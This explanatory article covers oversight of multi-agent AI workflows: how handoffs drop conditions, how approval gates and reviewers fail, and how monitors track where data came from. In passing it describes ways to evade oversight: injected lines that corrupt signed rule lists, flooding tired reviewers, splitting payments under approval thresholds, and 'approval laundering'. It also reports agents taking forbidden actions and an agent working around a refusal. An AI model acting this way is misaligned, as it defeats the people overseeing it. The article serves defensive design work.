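The main experiment had 1,296 episodes with six model configurations. In every episode, the reviewer had correctly found the obstacle, so a later failure can't be due to the reviewer missing it. In one example, somebody wants to send a redacted summary outside the company before a deadline, but the security review hasn't approved it. The missing approval appears in the handoff, but as a formality that shouldn't get in the way of the deadline. The executor acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

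To measure the damage, Sun and colleagues describe each condition by four fields: its stop status, the prerequisite that would lift it, the owner who can settle it, and a fallback that the next agent may use in the meantime. For the invoice, the fields would be "do not pay", "the supplier confirms the account by phone", "the finance manager" and "hold the invoice and request the call". They count a condition as deactivated if the handoff no longer presents it as an active restriction because the text omits it, postpones it or turns it into a caveat. They also count how often the executor chose an action that the original file forbids.

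| How the handoff treated the condition | Episodes | Deactivated | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed it on directly | 336 | 0% | 0% |
| Ownership deferral: left the approval to somebody downstream | 120 | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Multi-hop compression: summarised it several times over | 72 | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 72 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Plan assimilation: made it an adjustment to a plan already under way | 72 | 65.3% | 29.2% |
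| Precedent substitution: cited an earlier case or exception | 120 | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Shortened it but kept the fields | 72 | 27.8% | 0% |

Ownership deferral damaged fewer handoffs than multi-hop compression but led to forbidden actions nearly twice as often. The two results come from different parts of the experiment, so the comparison is loose, but the gap has a plausible explanation. A summary of a summary loses information without necessarily giving the executor a reason to go ahead. With ownership deferral, an old note can look like an authorization while no one in particular is responsible for obtaining a real one. For example, a payment agent could easily read "Finance will confirm the account in due course" as permission to pay now.

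In a separate comparison of summaries, with 48 episodes per version, testing only the final action would have missed the damage done by a single light summary. That summary deactivated 25% of the conditions, but the executor never chose a forbidden action. An ordinary handoff deactivated all of the conditions and led to forbidden actions in 54.2% of episodes. The longer chains also had different wording and formats, so this comparison can't show how much harm each additional summary does.

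### Repairing the record and checking the action

Sun and colleagues then inserted the missing information into 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged. They ran each version through two executor set-ups, giving 128 runs per row.

| Inserted into the handoff | Executor recognised the condition | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| All four fields | 99.2% | 0% |
| All but the stop status | 40.6% | 7.0% |
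| All but the prerequisite | 90.6% | 0% |
| All but the owner | 92.2% | 0% |
| All but the fallback | 91.4% | 0% |

The stop status mattered most. When the researchers added single fields to freshly written handoffs, the stop label alone cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while the prerequisite alone only cut them to 73.4%. Many damaged handoffs already mentioned that an approval was missing. What the executor lacked was the consequence, that it must therefore not act. The owner alone reduced forbidden actions to 21.9% and the fallback alone to 10.9%, perhaps because each implies that something is still open. (Inserting the fallback also replaced the handoff's recommended action, which may account for much of its effect.)

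But the experiment's design favours the label. Sun and colleagues told the executor to treat the handoff as authoritative, to choose a safe alternative if it contained an explicit blocker, and to proceed despite caveats. An executor with those instructions will naturally respond to a stop label. The other fields have uses that a single decision can't reveal. A payment agent that reads only "STOP" won't send the €48,000, but it also won't know whom to ask or what would lift the stop, so the invoice could sit unpaid until the supplier complains.

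The researchers also left the handoffs as they were and changed the executor's instructions. A mild instruction to check for visible authorization reduced forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%, or 2 runs in 128. A strict version reduced them to zero, as did showing the executor the result of a permission lookup. These versions also displayed the proposed action and the possible fallbacks, which may have helped. Because the handoffs were uncorrected, 95.3% of them still contained a deactivated condition.

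The damaged record matters as soon as another agent uses it. The payment agent may check its authority and refuse to pay, while the record still reads "account to be confirmed in due course". The notification agent, which has no such check, then writes to the supplier that the money is on its way. The next week, another agent finds the same sentence in the supplier's file. A workflow therefore needs both a check at the point of action, in case the record is wrong, and a correct record, since some agents that read it may not have a check.

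### How far do these results reach?

The percentages are a poor guide to how often conditions disappear in ordinary use. The tasks were synthetic, with fixed permissions and a short list of possible actions. The researchers prescribed the styles that weaken a condition, so the experiment measures what happens when a handoff is written that way. Some of the multi-agent chains were simulated within a single model response. Many real executors would also have access to the policy, or would at least have instructions to question a doubtful handoff.

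The models differed widely too. Across all styles, including the harmless ones, GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 58.3% of episodes when it reasoned before answering. The effect still appeared in seven other model configurations and in small trials with two common frameworks, AutoGen and LangGraph. Five other models judged 240 handoffs without knowing how they had been produced, and largely agreed about which conditions were still in force. They agreed less often (65%) with the researchers' automatic scoring of whether a handoff named the owner, so the results on that point are less certain.

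Other work suggests that conditions also weaken when nobody prescribes the change. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on financial governance in which the loss or weakening of policy facts rose from 0% with a single agent to 85% when an orchestrator passed the work to sub-agents. The result is for one fairly small model.

A handoff can also introduce permissions that nobody gave. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) studied agents that run out of room for their own history and hand a summary of it to their next instance. On new task instances, two AI readers confirmed a false permission in 0.1% of summaries by Qwen3-8B and 1.3% by gpt-oss-20b, and an invented restriction in 1.2% and 2.4% respectively. The readers saw only summaries that an automatic rule had flagged, so the true rates may be higher. In one case, a person approved a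 change and withdrew the approval two steps later. The summary kept the approval, and the next instance made the change in two of four runs. When Chu replaced the sentence about the approval with neutral filler, the next instance never made the change.

Of the 42 false permissions that Chu traced, 18 followed a withdrawn approval and 21 followed a remark by someone with no right to approve, such as "cron tweaks don't need approval" (cron runs scheduled jobs). Replacing the false sentences reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48, although Chu decided on the pooled comparison only after seeing results. Invented restrictions had a less certain effect on the next instance. They fell from 1.8% to 0.3% of summaries on new tasks when the instructions stated where requirements come from instead of just "Some actions need approval."

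### What the handoff record should contain

For the €48,000 invoice, a record that meets these difficulties could look like this:

```
TASK          Pay the supplier's invoice, €48,000
CHECKED       Amount against the purchase order: matches
NOT CHECKED   Who holds the new account

AUTHORITY     From the finance manager to the payment agent
  Covers      Invoices up to €50,000, verified accounts only
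  Expires     Friday, 18:00
  Onward      May delegate lookups, may not delegate payments

CONDITION 1   STOP (open)
  Forbidden   Paying the new account; telling the supplier
              that the money is on its way
  Until       The supplier confirms the account by phone,
              on a number the company already had
  Owner       Finance manager
  Meanwhile   Hold the invoice and ask her to arrange the call
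  Source      Payment policy, rule on changed accounts (quoted)
  Evidence    None yet

ACCOUNTABLE   Finance manager
```

The condition starts with the four fields from Sun and colleagues. It includes the source to prevent the false permissions Chu describes, because an agent that has to cite a rule or a named approver can't so easily treat a passing remark as permission. If the finance manager lifts the stop and later changes her mind, the record should keep both decisions with their times, so that the next summary doesn't present the earlier one as current. The condition also includes "not checked" because "checked" alone is ambiguous.

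Putting limits in a fixed format doesn't guarantee that agents will respect them. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a fixed data format preserved limits on the use of information no more reliably than free text. In their own study, an orchestrator turned each requirement in a request into an exact quotation plus a rule that a program could test. The program discarded any item whose quotation wasn't in the request, signed the list cryptographically to make later changes detectable, and checked the final decision against every rule. When an attacker altered a requirement on the way, 79.2% of runs with unsigned lists ended in a violation, while none of the runs with signed lists did. The program also caught 78.7% of the decisions that broke a requirement, compared with 59.0% for a language model given the same material.

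The weak point was the step before signing. A single malicious line, placed where the orchestrator would read it, raised the rate of unsafe decisions with signed lists from 14.6% to 37.5% for Qwen3-8B and from 16.7% to 97.2% for gemma-4-12b. In each of those cases, the list was already wrong when the program signed it. Stricter checks before signing blocked all of these attacks, which followed fixed templates, but also rejected 11.1% to 45.8% of harmless requests, depending on the model.

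For a standing rule such as the one on changed accounts, it is therefore better for a person to write the condition once than for an agent to extract it from each invoice. An ordinary program should then copy the condition unchanged at each handoff. Agents can add their own summaries beside it, but only the owner can close the condition, and only with the evidence attached. Just before transferring any money, the payment tool should read the condition and the current authority directly instead of relying on the payment agent's account of them.

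All this takes effort, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that short, predictable, low-stakes tasks can do without most of it. The lookup agent, for example, needs only the account number, the question of who holds the account, and permission to read that one entry until it has an answer.

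## Which actions should wait for approval, and do reviewers stop the bad ones?

The handoff record for the €48,000 invoice forbids payment until the supplier confirms the new account, and only the finance manager can lift that stop. She can manage this for one invoice, but if the company handles 400 a week and every step of each one needs her approval, she will spend about two seconds on each request, whether the invoice is real or forged. The company therefore has to choose which actions wait for approval, and it needs to know how often reviewers refuse a bad request. In the two main experiments, participants approved between 24% and 67% of the requests that went beyond the task or the permission given, depending on how the request reached them.

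### Four places for a gate

| Gate on | What the reviewer judges | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | The intended steps and limits, before any work | Changing course is still cheap | Agents may do something else |
| A single action | One call, such as a bank transfer | Last chance before an irreversible step | Many requests, each with little context |
| The output | Finished work that the system is holding back | One decision covers many steps | Too late for anything that has already left the system |
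| A sample afterwards | Completed cases | Cheap, and good at finding patterns | Prevents nothing in the cases it finds |

GitLab, which makes software for developers, recommends putting the main approval gate on the plan, because an agent's approach and assumptions are fixed by the time it has written the code, and reviewers then tend to correct details rather than overturn a bad plan. This is a vendor's advice with no measurements to support it, and it suits software projects, where each task has its own plan. The plan for paying an invoice is the same every week, so the finance manager can approve it once, but that approval won't catch the changed bank details, which only turn up during a run.

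A gate on the output works if the system can hold the output back. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a file system that does this for agents working on a user's computer. The agent's changes go into a staging area, and the user reviews them together at the end, before any reach the real files. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as with the usual prompts (99%), and users had to answer fewer questions. A payments department could similarly have its payment agent prepare the day's transfers as a batch for the finance manager to release at four o'clock. Seeing the transfers together, she might notice that two invoices go to the same new account, which she would likely miss if she approved each one separately. But a staging area can't hold back every effect. Once an agent has read a password, the user can't undo that, so the file system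 has a separate gate for access to sensitive files.

Leaving all review to the end has another drawback, because an early mistake can spoil all the later work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps for this reason.

Reviewing a random sample of payments is better for finding repeated errors than for stopping individual ones. It could reveal that the checking agent has misread one supplier's layout all month, but it's a poor defence against a single forged invoice. If one payment in a hundred is wrong, a random sample of 20 has only an 18% chance of containing a wrong one, and a sample of 100 has a 63% chance.

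An approval gate should cover every way an agent can produce the same effect. In 77 of the 290 reports of file damage and related weaknesses that Zhong and colleagues collected, a rule covered the agent's built-in file tools but not the command line, where the agent could do the same thing. If the payment agent can send money both through the bank's interface and by adding a line to the weekly payment file, a gate on the interface alone won't stop payments made through the file.

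### When is a review worth its cost?

The basic rule is to ask when the expected loss that a review would prevent is greater than the cost of the review:

```
p × r × L > c

p   probability that the action is bad
r   probability that the reviewer stops it if it is bad
L   loss if it goes ahead
c   cost of the review: time, delay, and good actions wrongly refused
```

Suppose one in 200 invoices with changed bank details is fraudulent. The finance manager stops nine in ten of these frauds by phoning the supplier, and each call and the delay it causes cost €30. For the €48,000 invoice, the call prevents an expected loss of 0.005 × 0.9 × €48,000 = €216, so it is worthwhile. If the money were going to an account the company had used for years, and the chance of fraud were one in 100,000, the same call would prevent an expected loss of 43 cents.

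Suppose instead that she doesn't phone, but only glances at "Approve payment of €48,000?" and stops one fraud in 20. The glance prevents €12 of expected loss and costs perhaps €1, so it passes the test too, but €228 of the €240 expected loss remains. A review that passes may therefore still be a bad one, and improving r may be worth more than adding gates.

Companies rarely know p and L, so guidelines use signs that one of them is high. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a companion report to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, list the four triggers in Singapore's framework for agents: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits set by the user. Irreversibility raises L because the loss can't be recovered, and unusual behaviour raises p. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* sorts actions into tiers. Reading needs no approval,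 a low-risk change needs one reviewer, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter checks, such as several reviewers or confirmation through a separate channel. Under either scheme, the €48,000 transfer waits for approval, and the intake agent can read the invoice without asking.

### A reviewer with limited capacity

The rule above treats r as a fixed number, but a person who has already answered 60 requests today probably reads the next one less carefully. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, put this into a model. The data are 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package or deleting a folder. Turan labelled each one as safe, as needing approval or as one to block. A program gave every action a risk score, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the others, and sent those above a threshold to a reviewer. Each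 decision had a cost:

| Label | Let through automatically | Send to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Block | 50 | 1 |

If an action is either safe or one to block, sending it to the reviewer carries a penalty of 1 either way, while letting it through carries an expected penalty of 50 times the probability that it should be blocked. The program should therefore ask the reviewer whenever that probability is above 2%. On this set of mostly difficult actions, the policy with the lowest penalty sent the reviewer almost everything. That result depends on Turan's choice of 50 and on a reviewer who never makes a mistake.

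Turan then replaced the perfect reviewer with one who tires:

```
r(l) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, l − C))
```

Here l is the number of requests the reviewer has handled, and C is the number she can handle before her attention drops. With C = 25, she judges the first 25 requests perfectly, and each further request lowers her reliability by two percentage points. Her 50th review is 50% reliable. From the 65th onwards, she stops one dangerous action in five.

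| Capacity C | Best share of actions to review | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With C = 25, reviewing everything let through 57% of the dangerous actions, compared with 42% at the best middle rate. Most of this follows from the formula, which puts the reviewer's average reliability over 125 reviews at about 48%. At that reliability, roughly half of the dangerous actions would get through even if they were spread evenly along the queue.

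This is a simulation that did not measure fatigue in real reviewers. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and states that the result follows from it. One person labelled all 125 actions, and 83 counted as dangerous, a far higher share than in a normal queue of invoices. The formula also has no term for rest. Five reviewers with 25 requests each would stop every dangerous action that reached them, so the model supports hiring more reviewers as much as it supports asking for approval less often.

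The threshold also depends partly on how much risk a reviewer tolerates. When Turan had a language model label the actions in the roles of three reviewers, the labels agreed moderately across roles (a kappa of 0.52). The model labeled 87 of the actions safe in the pragmatic role and 45 in the cautious one. More data won't settle whose tolerance for risk should apply, so someone with authority over the workflow has to decide.

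If reviewers tire, an attacker can exploit it. In Turan's simulation, an attacker hides one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. When the workflow sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. When it sends 26%, the attack fails until there are about 100 harmless actions. An attacker who wanted the finance manager to miss a forged account number could first send her dozens of trivial corrections to addresses and invoice references, which is a good reason to keep such corrections out of the queue for bank account changes.

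### What people approved in experiments

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, six of which broke a restriction the user had set. Each of four groups of 20 saw a different screen. The simplest showed a short description of the action. The next added the exact details of the call, and the third added the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The last screen contained the same facts as the log but arranged them around the consequence. It quoted the restriction, linked the relevant earlier steps, and stated in one place what the action would cause.

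| Screen | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement, from 55.0% to 32.5%, came from giving people the facts. Arranging the facts gave a further adjusted reduction of 7.9 percentage points, but this gain is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. People decided faster with the arranged version than with the log. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance, and half of the requests were bad, which may have kept participants unusually alert. In a real queue, where perhaps one request in 500 is bad, people could well approve a larger share of the bad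 ones.

A second experiment tested when people should decide. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people who didn't work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. Another judged only the actions that a language model had flagged as doubtful. The third wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

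| | Approved each action | Model screened first | Wrote rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved, when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The group that wrote rules blocked the least, even though the rules were meant to give people firmer control. This was partly because they seldom decided anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they usually said yes. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group.

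It isn't clear why this group was so willing to approve. Some of the most cautious people had written "never" and so didn't see the request, which raises the approval rate among those who did. This doesn't fully explain it, because the 40% already includes the actions that "never" rules blocked. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. The groups are also not strictly comparable, because Yan assigned later recruits only to the group with rules. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference from the group that approved each action was statistically reliable.

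Some of what the study counts as overreach may have been welcome. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, though nobody had asked it to, and it would be odd to call that a failure of oversight. The lounge pass is a better test of oversight. Of the people asked to approve each action, 32% let it through, compared with 61% of those with rules who saw the request.

These results fit awkwardly with Turan's model. The people who answered all 18 requests blocked the most overreach, and those who saw only the ten doubtful ones did no better, even though seven of those ten were bad. Yan's experiment can't show what happens at the 200th request, because both groups saw fewer requests than the capacity of 25 that Turan used as a middle case, and the whole session took about 11 minutes. But it suggests that cutting the number of requests won't by itself make people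 refuse more of the bad ones.

### What happens at work

The only evidence over longer periods is self-reported. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. 33.6% also said they had become less careful over time. People probably overstate their own diligence, so they may review requests less carefully than they reported.

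In the same survey, though, 76.6% said they look more closely when an agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% when a request is unexpected. One interviewee, however, described almost giving up on review when a delivery was due in three hours. An approval gate in a payments department would have the same problem on the last working day of the month.

Salerno and colleagues also report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its requests. This rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully they review, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 93% if 93% of the requests were harmless. To tell careful reviewers from careless ones, a company has to know how they handle bad requests. One way to find out is to slip in a few test requests that they should refuse. In a payments department, the payment tool must be unable to carry out the test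 requests.

Of the 290 public reports Zhong and colleagues studied, 158 describe confirmed damage, and the rest describe demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. Failures of human review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had switched off approval prompts or approved everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the action would do (some reports fall under both). Approving `python3 setup.py`, for example, means approving whatever that script contains. The loss was permanent in 40% of the reports that show whether it could be recovered.

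The 80 cases show that losing the files for good is a realistic outcome. We can't tell from public reports how often such damage happens, because nobody reports the sessions that went well. The cases also don't prove that approving everything is more dangerous than answering prompts, since nobody knows how many people do each.

### Permitted steps, forbidden result

A careful reviewer can still approve something she has forbidden if the problem arose in an earlier step. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure. In their example, a user tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, and the file name looks ordinary. Only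 the file's history shows that sending it breaks the user's restriction.

The four-agent workflow can fail in the same way without any single agent exceeding its rights. If the intake agent is allowed to update supplier files from incoming mail, and the payment agent is allowed to pay invoices to the account on file, a forged email can redirect €48,000. Splitting a payment can also avoid approval. If only payments above €20,000 need approval, three payments of €16,000 to the same account can go through without it.

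To catch the first kind of failure, a system must record where its data came from. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor, an ordinary program that watches the agent's tool calls instead of relying on the agent's description of them. When the agent writes a file, the file inherits the origins of all its source material, even if the agent used only part of it. Before an action with outside effects, the monitor compares these origins with the user's restrictions and reports that the action is allowed, that it is a violation, or that the evidence is incomplete. In the invoice example, the account number would be labeled "from an email", and the payment tool would reject it until the record of the phone call was attached.

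In tests with two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the agents carried out a forbidden action in 52 and 58 of 120 runs under attack. When the monitor could block them, they did so in only 6 and 7 runs. The number of legitimate runs completed fell slightly, from 104 to 100 for one model and from 110 to 106 for the other. In a separate test, the monitor found 86.2% of the cumulative violations, but only 60.0% when the researchers removed the links between files and their sources, and 20.0% when it had no memory of earlier steps.

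However, it needs complete records of the agents' activity. With incomplete records, it found 63.8% of the violations, and blocking every doubtful case cut completion of legitimate tasks to 76.7%. A company would have incomplete records if its agents used an outside service that doesn't share its logs.

The human reviewers benefited less. When a violation depended on several steps, they approved it in 7 of 30 decisions with the consequence screen and in 7 of 30 with the plain log. The sample is small, but it suggests leaving such chains to a program when the rule is clear enough for a program to apply.

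### Approving one payment and making another

An approval is also useless if the action that runs differs from the one the user approved. Hossain and colleagues cite work by Wang on this problem in coding agents, where it is called "approval laundering". It can happen without an attack. The finance manager might approve "pay the supplier €48,000 to the account on file", and the intake agent might then change the account number in the file. The payment agent would send exactly the request she approved, but the money would go to a different account.

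Binding the approval to the exact arguments prevents this. Hossain and colleagues recommend showing the reviewer the tool, the material and the recipient as the monitor recorded them, and checking again if any of these change. In the payment workflow, it could work like this:

1. The payment tool fills in every value before it asks, so the request contains the full account number and not "the account on file". For an attachment, it uses the content as well as the name.
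2. The finance manager sees those values, and the workflow computes a fingerprint of them, as it does to detect repeated calls.
3. Her approval is stored with that fingerprint and is good for one payment.
4. Just before the transfer, the tool computes the fingerprint again from what it is about to send to the bank. If the two differ, it discards the approval and asks again.

If she corrects the amount, the approval applies to the corrected version. The company also has to decide which fields the fingerprint covers. If it covers all of them, a change to a payment's internal comment after approval would send the whole request back to her. The fingerprint can therefore leave out fields that don't affect where the money goes or what the supplier receives. An approval also needs an expiry time, because facts may change while the request's arguments stay the same.

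A refusal should apply more broadly than an approval. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and took another approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusal. Salerno and colleagues therefore want users to be able to distinguish refusing one action from ruling out an approach. If the finance manager refuses the €48,000 transfer because of the account, the refusal should cover every payment to that account, whatever the amount and whichever agent proposes it. If she refuses because the amount is wrong, an agent may submit a corrected request.

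### Fewer gates or blanket approval?

Some users conclude that they might as well approve everything. One interviewee told Salerno and colleagues that confirming an action every ten seconds defeats the point of using an agent. If a reviewer approves nearly every request without reading it, removing the approval step loses little protection, saves her time, and no longer implies that she is in control. Users who approve everything in advance can still pay attention. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic found experienced users approve more automatically but also interrupt their agents more often.

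This position is reasonable for work that somebody can inspect and undo, but not for bank transfers, because a person watching four agents is unlikely to interrupt one before the money leaves. Bengio and colleagues agree that nobody can approve every action in a long task, but they conclude that people should make decisions at defined points, chosen by risk and reversibility.

Fewer and better gates stop more bad requests only if the triggers send reviewers enough of the bad ones. We can estimate how many from the figures in Hossain and colleagues. Reviewing a request took a median of 16.3 seconds with the short description and 33.2 seconds with the consequence screen, so a reviewer with just enough time to check every request with the short description could check only about half of them with the consequence screen. She would stop 45% of the bad requests she reviews with the short description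 and 76% with the consequence screen. If the workflow picked half of the requests at random, she would stop only 38% of all the bad ones, compared with 45% if she reviewed every request with the short description. For her to do better than 45%, the triggers have to send her more than about 59% of the bad requests (45 divided by 76).

A simple trigger such as "the bank details have changed" would probably meet that threshold for payment fraud. "The agent has low confidence" might not, because the payment agent could be confident about a well-made forgery. The calculation uses laboratory rates and ignores reviewer fatigue, which would favour the smaller number of reviews. But it shows why a company should look at its past errors before it removes gates. If the gates it keeps would have missed most of those errors, it is better off with many quick reviews, or with more reviewers.

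On balance, the evidence favours letting agents work freely where the system holds their changes back, and requiring approval for payments, deletions and anything that leaves the company. It also favours using the time saved to improve what reviewers see. None of the studies tested this combination over months of real work, so a company that adopts it should measure whether its reviewers still refuse bad requests in week 20.

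### Standing permissions

A standing permission is a middle option between asking every time and never asking. A reviewer approves a type of action once, and later actions of that type go ahead without her. AWS accepts this for routine work but points out that she then has to make her judgment when she grants the permission. This requires her to imagine the later cases, which Yan's participants mostly declined to do.

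The scope of a standing permission matters most. Zhong and colleagues show a prompt in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asks to replace one word in one file and offers an option not to ask again for that editing command. A user who accepts that option approves much more than the replacement. AWS advises tying each permission to a particular command, form of parameters or resource, and rules out permissions for all future actions of a type. It also recommends excluding riskier actions or reconfirming them at intervals, and having a way to audit and revoke every grant. In the invoice workflow, "pay this supplier's monthly rent, €3,200, to the account ending 4417" is a sound standing permission. "Pay known suppliers" is too broad because it would cover the forged invoice, which comes from a known supplier.

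Another weakness of rules about broad categories is that a program has to recognise what belongs in each one. Yan tested a language model that sorted tools by their descriptions. With a simulated "never" rule for each category of action, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule should have covered, and stopped 4% that it shouldn't have.

Bengio and colleagues describe a gradual approach, in which agents earn more freedom by performing reliably. Only a long record is good evidence of reliability. If the payment agent has made 300 payments without an error, its true error rate could still be about 1%, at 95% confidence. For a €48,000 invoice, that could mean an expected loss of €480 per payment, much more than a review costs. Somebody must also have verified the payments, because approvals clicked without reading are no evidence about the agent. Salerno and colleagues warn against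 treating repeated approval as a preference, since it may only reflect habit or a deadline.

### Agents as reviewers

One agent could approve another's actions without the boredom a human reviewer might feel by the 200th request. Yan's second group is a small test of this. A model screened 18 actions and flagged for human review all seven that went beyond the task, but only three of the 11 that the task required. The people who then decided approved 46% of the flagged overreach, so the model was more reliable than they were in this case.

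In Turan's test, a language model did much worse. To let no dangerous action through, it had to send nearly all the safe ones to the reviewer as well, and a stronger model did only slightly better. Turan had deliberately chosen ambiguous and disguised commands, which explains part of the difference. Yan's model was also given the participant's task, which probably matters a lot, whereas Turan's scored the risk of each action. When Hossain and colleagues stopped their monitor from comparing actions with the user's restrictions, it found 37.5% of the cumulative violations instead of 86.2%, and its false alarms on 120 harmless actions rose from 5 to 15. An agent that reviews payments should therefore receive the company's exact rule on changed accounts rather than a general instruction to look for anything risky.

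A reviewing agent can also fall for the same trick as the agent it reviews. For example, a hidden instruction in a forged email may mislead both agents if they both read it. AWS therefore wants fixed rules to decide how risky an action is, with the option of adding a language model's opinion that the rules check again. The debates that Pitre and colleagues studied suggest that two agents running on the same model may also share blind spots.

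One way to get the benefit without the danger is to let the reviewing agent add stops but never remove them. If the invoice for a €900 payment looks odd, the agent can hold the payment even though no rule covers it and send it to the finance manager with its reasons, but it cannot approve the €48,000 transfer in her place. If a hidden instruction misleads the agent, the workflow is no less safe than it was without it, as long as nobody has removed another gate because the agent seemed to make it unnecessary.

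## How can one agent challenge another and be heard?

A reviewing agent can safely be allowed to add stops, as long as it can't remove any. But many doubts are too minor to justify a stop. If an agent checking invoices could only freeze a payment or stay silent, it would have to either block an invoice over an unfamiliar letterhead or leave the letterhead unreported. A workflow therefore needs challenges of different strengths, with rules for who may raise each kind and what clears it.

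### Four levels of challenge

| Level | Who may raise it | Evidence it must carry | What clears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | Any agent that reads the record | A sentence on what looks odd | Nothing; it stays in the record while work continues |
| Required reply | Any agent that receives the work | The doubtful entry and a question about it | An answer with a source, or a correction |
| Return for revision | The agent assigned to check that step | The requirement and the place where the work fails it | A new version that passes the same check |
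| Veto | An agent or person named in advance for that rule | The rule and the facts that trigger it | The missing evidence, or a decision by the rule's owner |

A required reply suits a question such as "Which document did this account number come from?" Other work can continue in the meantime, but if the intake agent still hasn't answered when the payment tool is about to run, the question should become a veto.

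Returning work helps only if the agent that did it can fix the problem. If the intake agent has misread the amount, it can read the invoice again. But it can't resolve a doubt about the new account number that way, because the record already matches the email. If the checking agent sends that record back, the intake agent can satisfy it only by changing a correct entry, perhaps by restoring the old number. The €48,000 payment needs a veto that lasts until the supplier has confirmed the account by phone.

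The evidence for a challenge should let somebody settle the point. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) instructs debating agents to provide decisive tests, such as a mismatch with the specification, a contradiction or a counterexample. For example, the intake agent can settle "the invoice says €48,000 and the record says €84,000" in seconds, but it has nothing to test if the challenge is only "the amount looks wrong". Comments should be exempt, since an agent often notices that something is odd before it can show why.

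### Speaking up in the cockpit

An agent that has the right to object may not use it. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "authority gradient" from aviation, where it describes differences in rank, experience and ability so large that they impede communication. A senior person may give incomplete instructions because they overestimate what a junior knows, and the junior may not dare to question those instructions. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that training AI agents to follow instructions and please users could have a similar effect. This would widen an agent's "zone of indifference", the range of requests it carries out without question.

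Their remedy is "dynamic cognitive friction". An agent should notice when a request breaks no safety rule but is ambiguous enough in context to justify questioning the delegator or asking a person to verify it. They don't test this, and it relies on judgement that a compliant agent may lack. A fixed question is more dependable. For example, before any payment to a changed account, the workflow could require the payment agent to name the document that confirms the account holder.

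Tomašev and colleagues also want steeper authority gradients for irreversible tasks, which seems to conflict with their warning. A workflow can follow both pieces of advice if it separates the authority to approve an action from the right to object to it. For example, only the finance manager can release the €48,000, but even the lookup agent can question the payment.

Research on aircrews shows that a warning can be raised and still be ignored. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, analysed cockpit transcripts from 172 accidents and found that someone in the crew had raised a hazard in all but two. Before Kalitta 808 stalled and crashed, the flight engineer warned twice about the falling airspeed while the others were looking for a strobe light that marked the landing. On Air Canada 621, the first officer said that the aircraft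 was low on the glide path, and the captain replied "Okay", which the researchers coded as ignoring the warning.

In Bienefeld and Grote (2012), *Silence That May Kill*, by contrast, 1,751 crew members reported staying silent in half of the situations where they could have spoken up, mainly because they feared damaging relationships or being punished, or were under operational pressure. The two findings are compatible because the survey covered people's past experience in general, while the recordings come from flights in serious danger, where one remark was enough for a crew to count as having spoken up. Recordings of accidents also leave out the flights that a warning saved.

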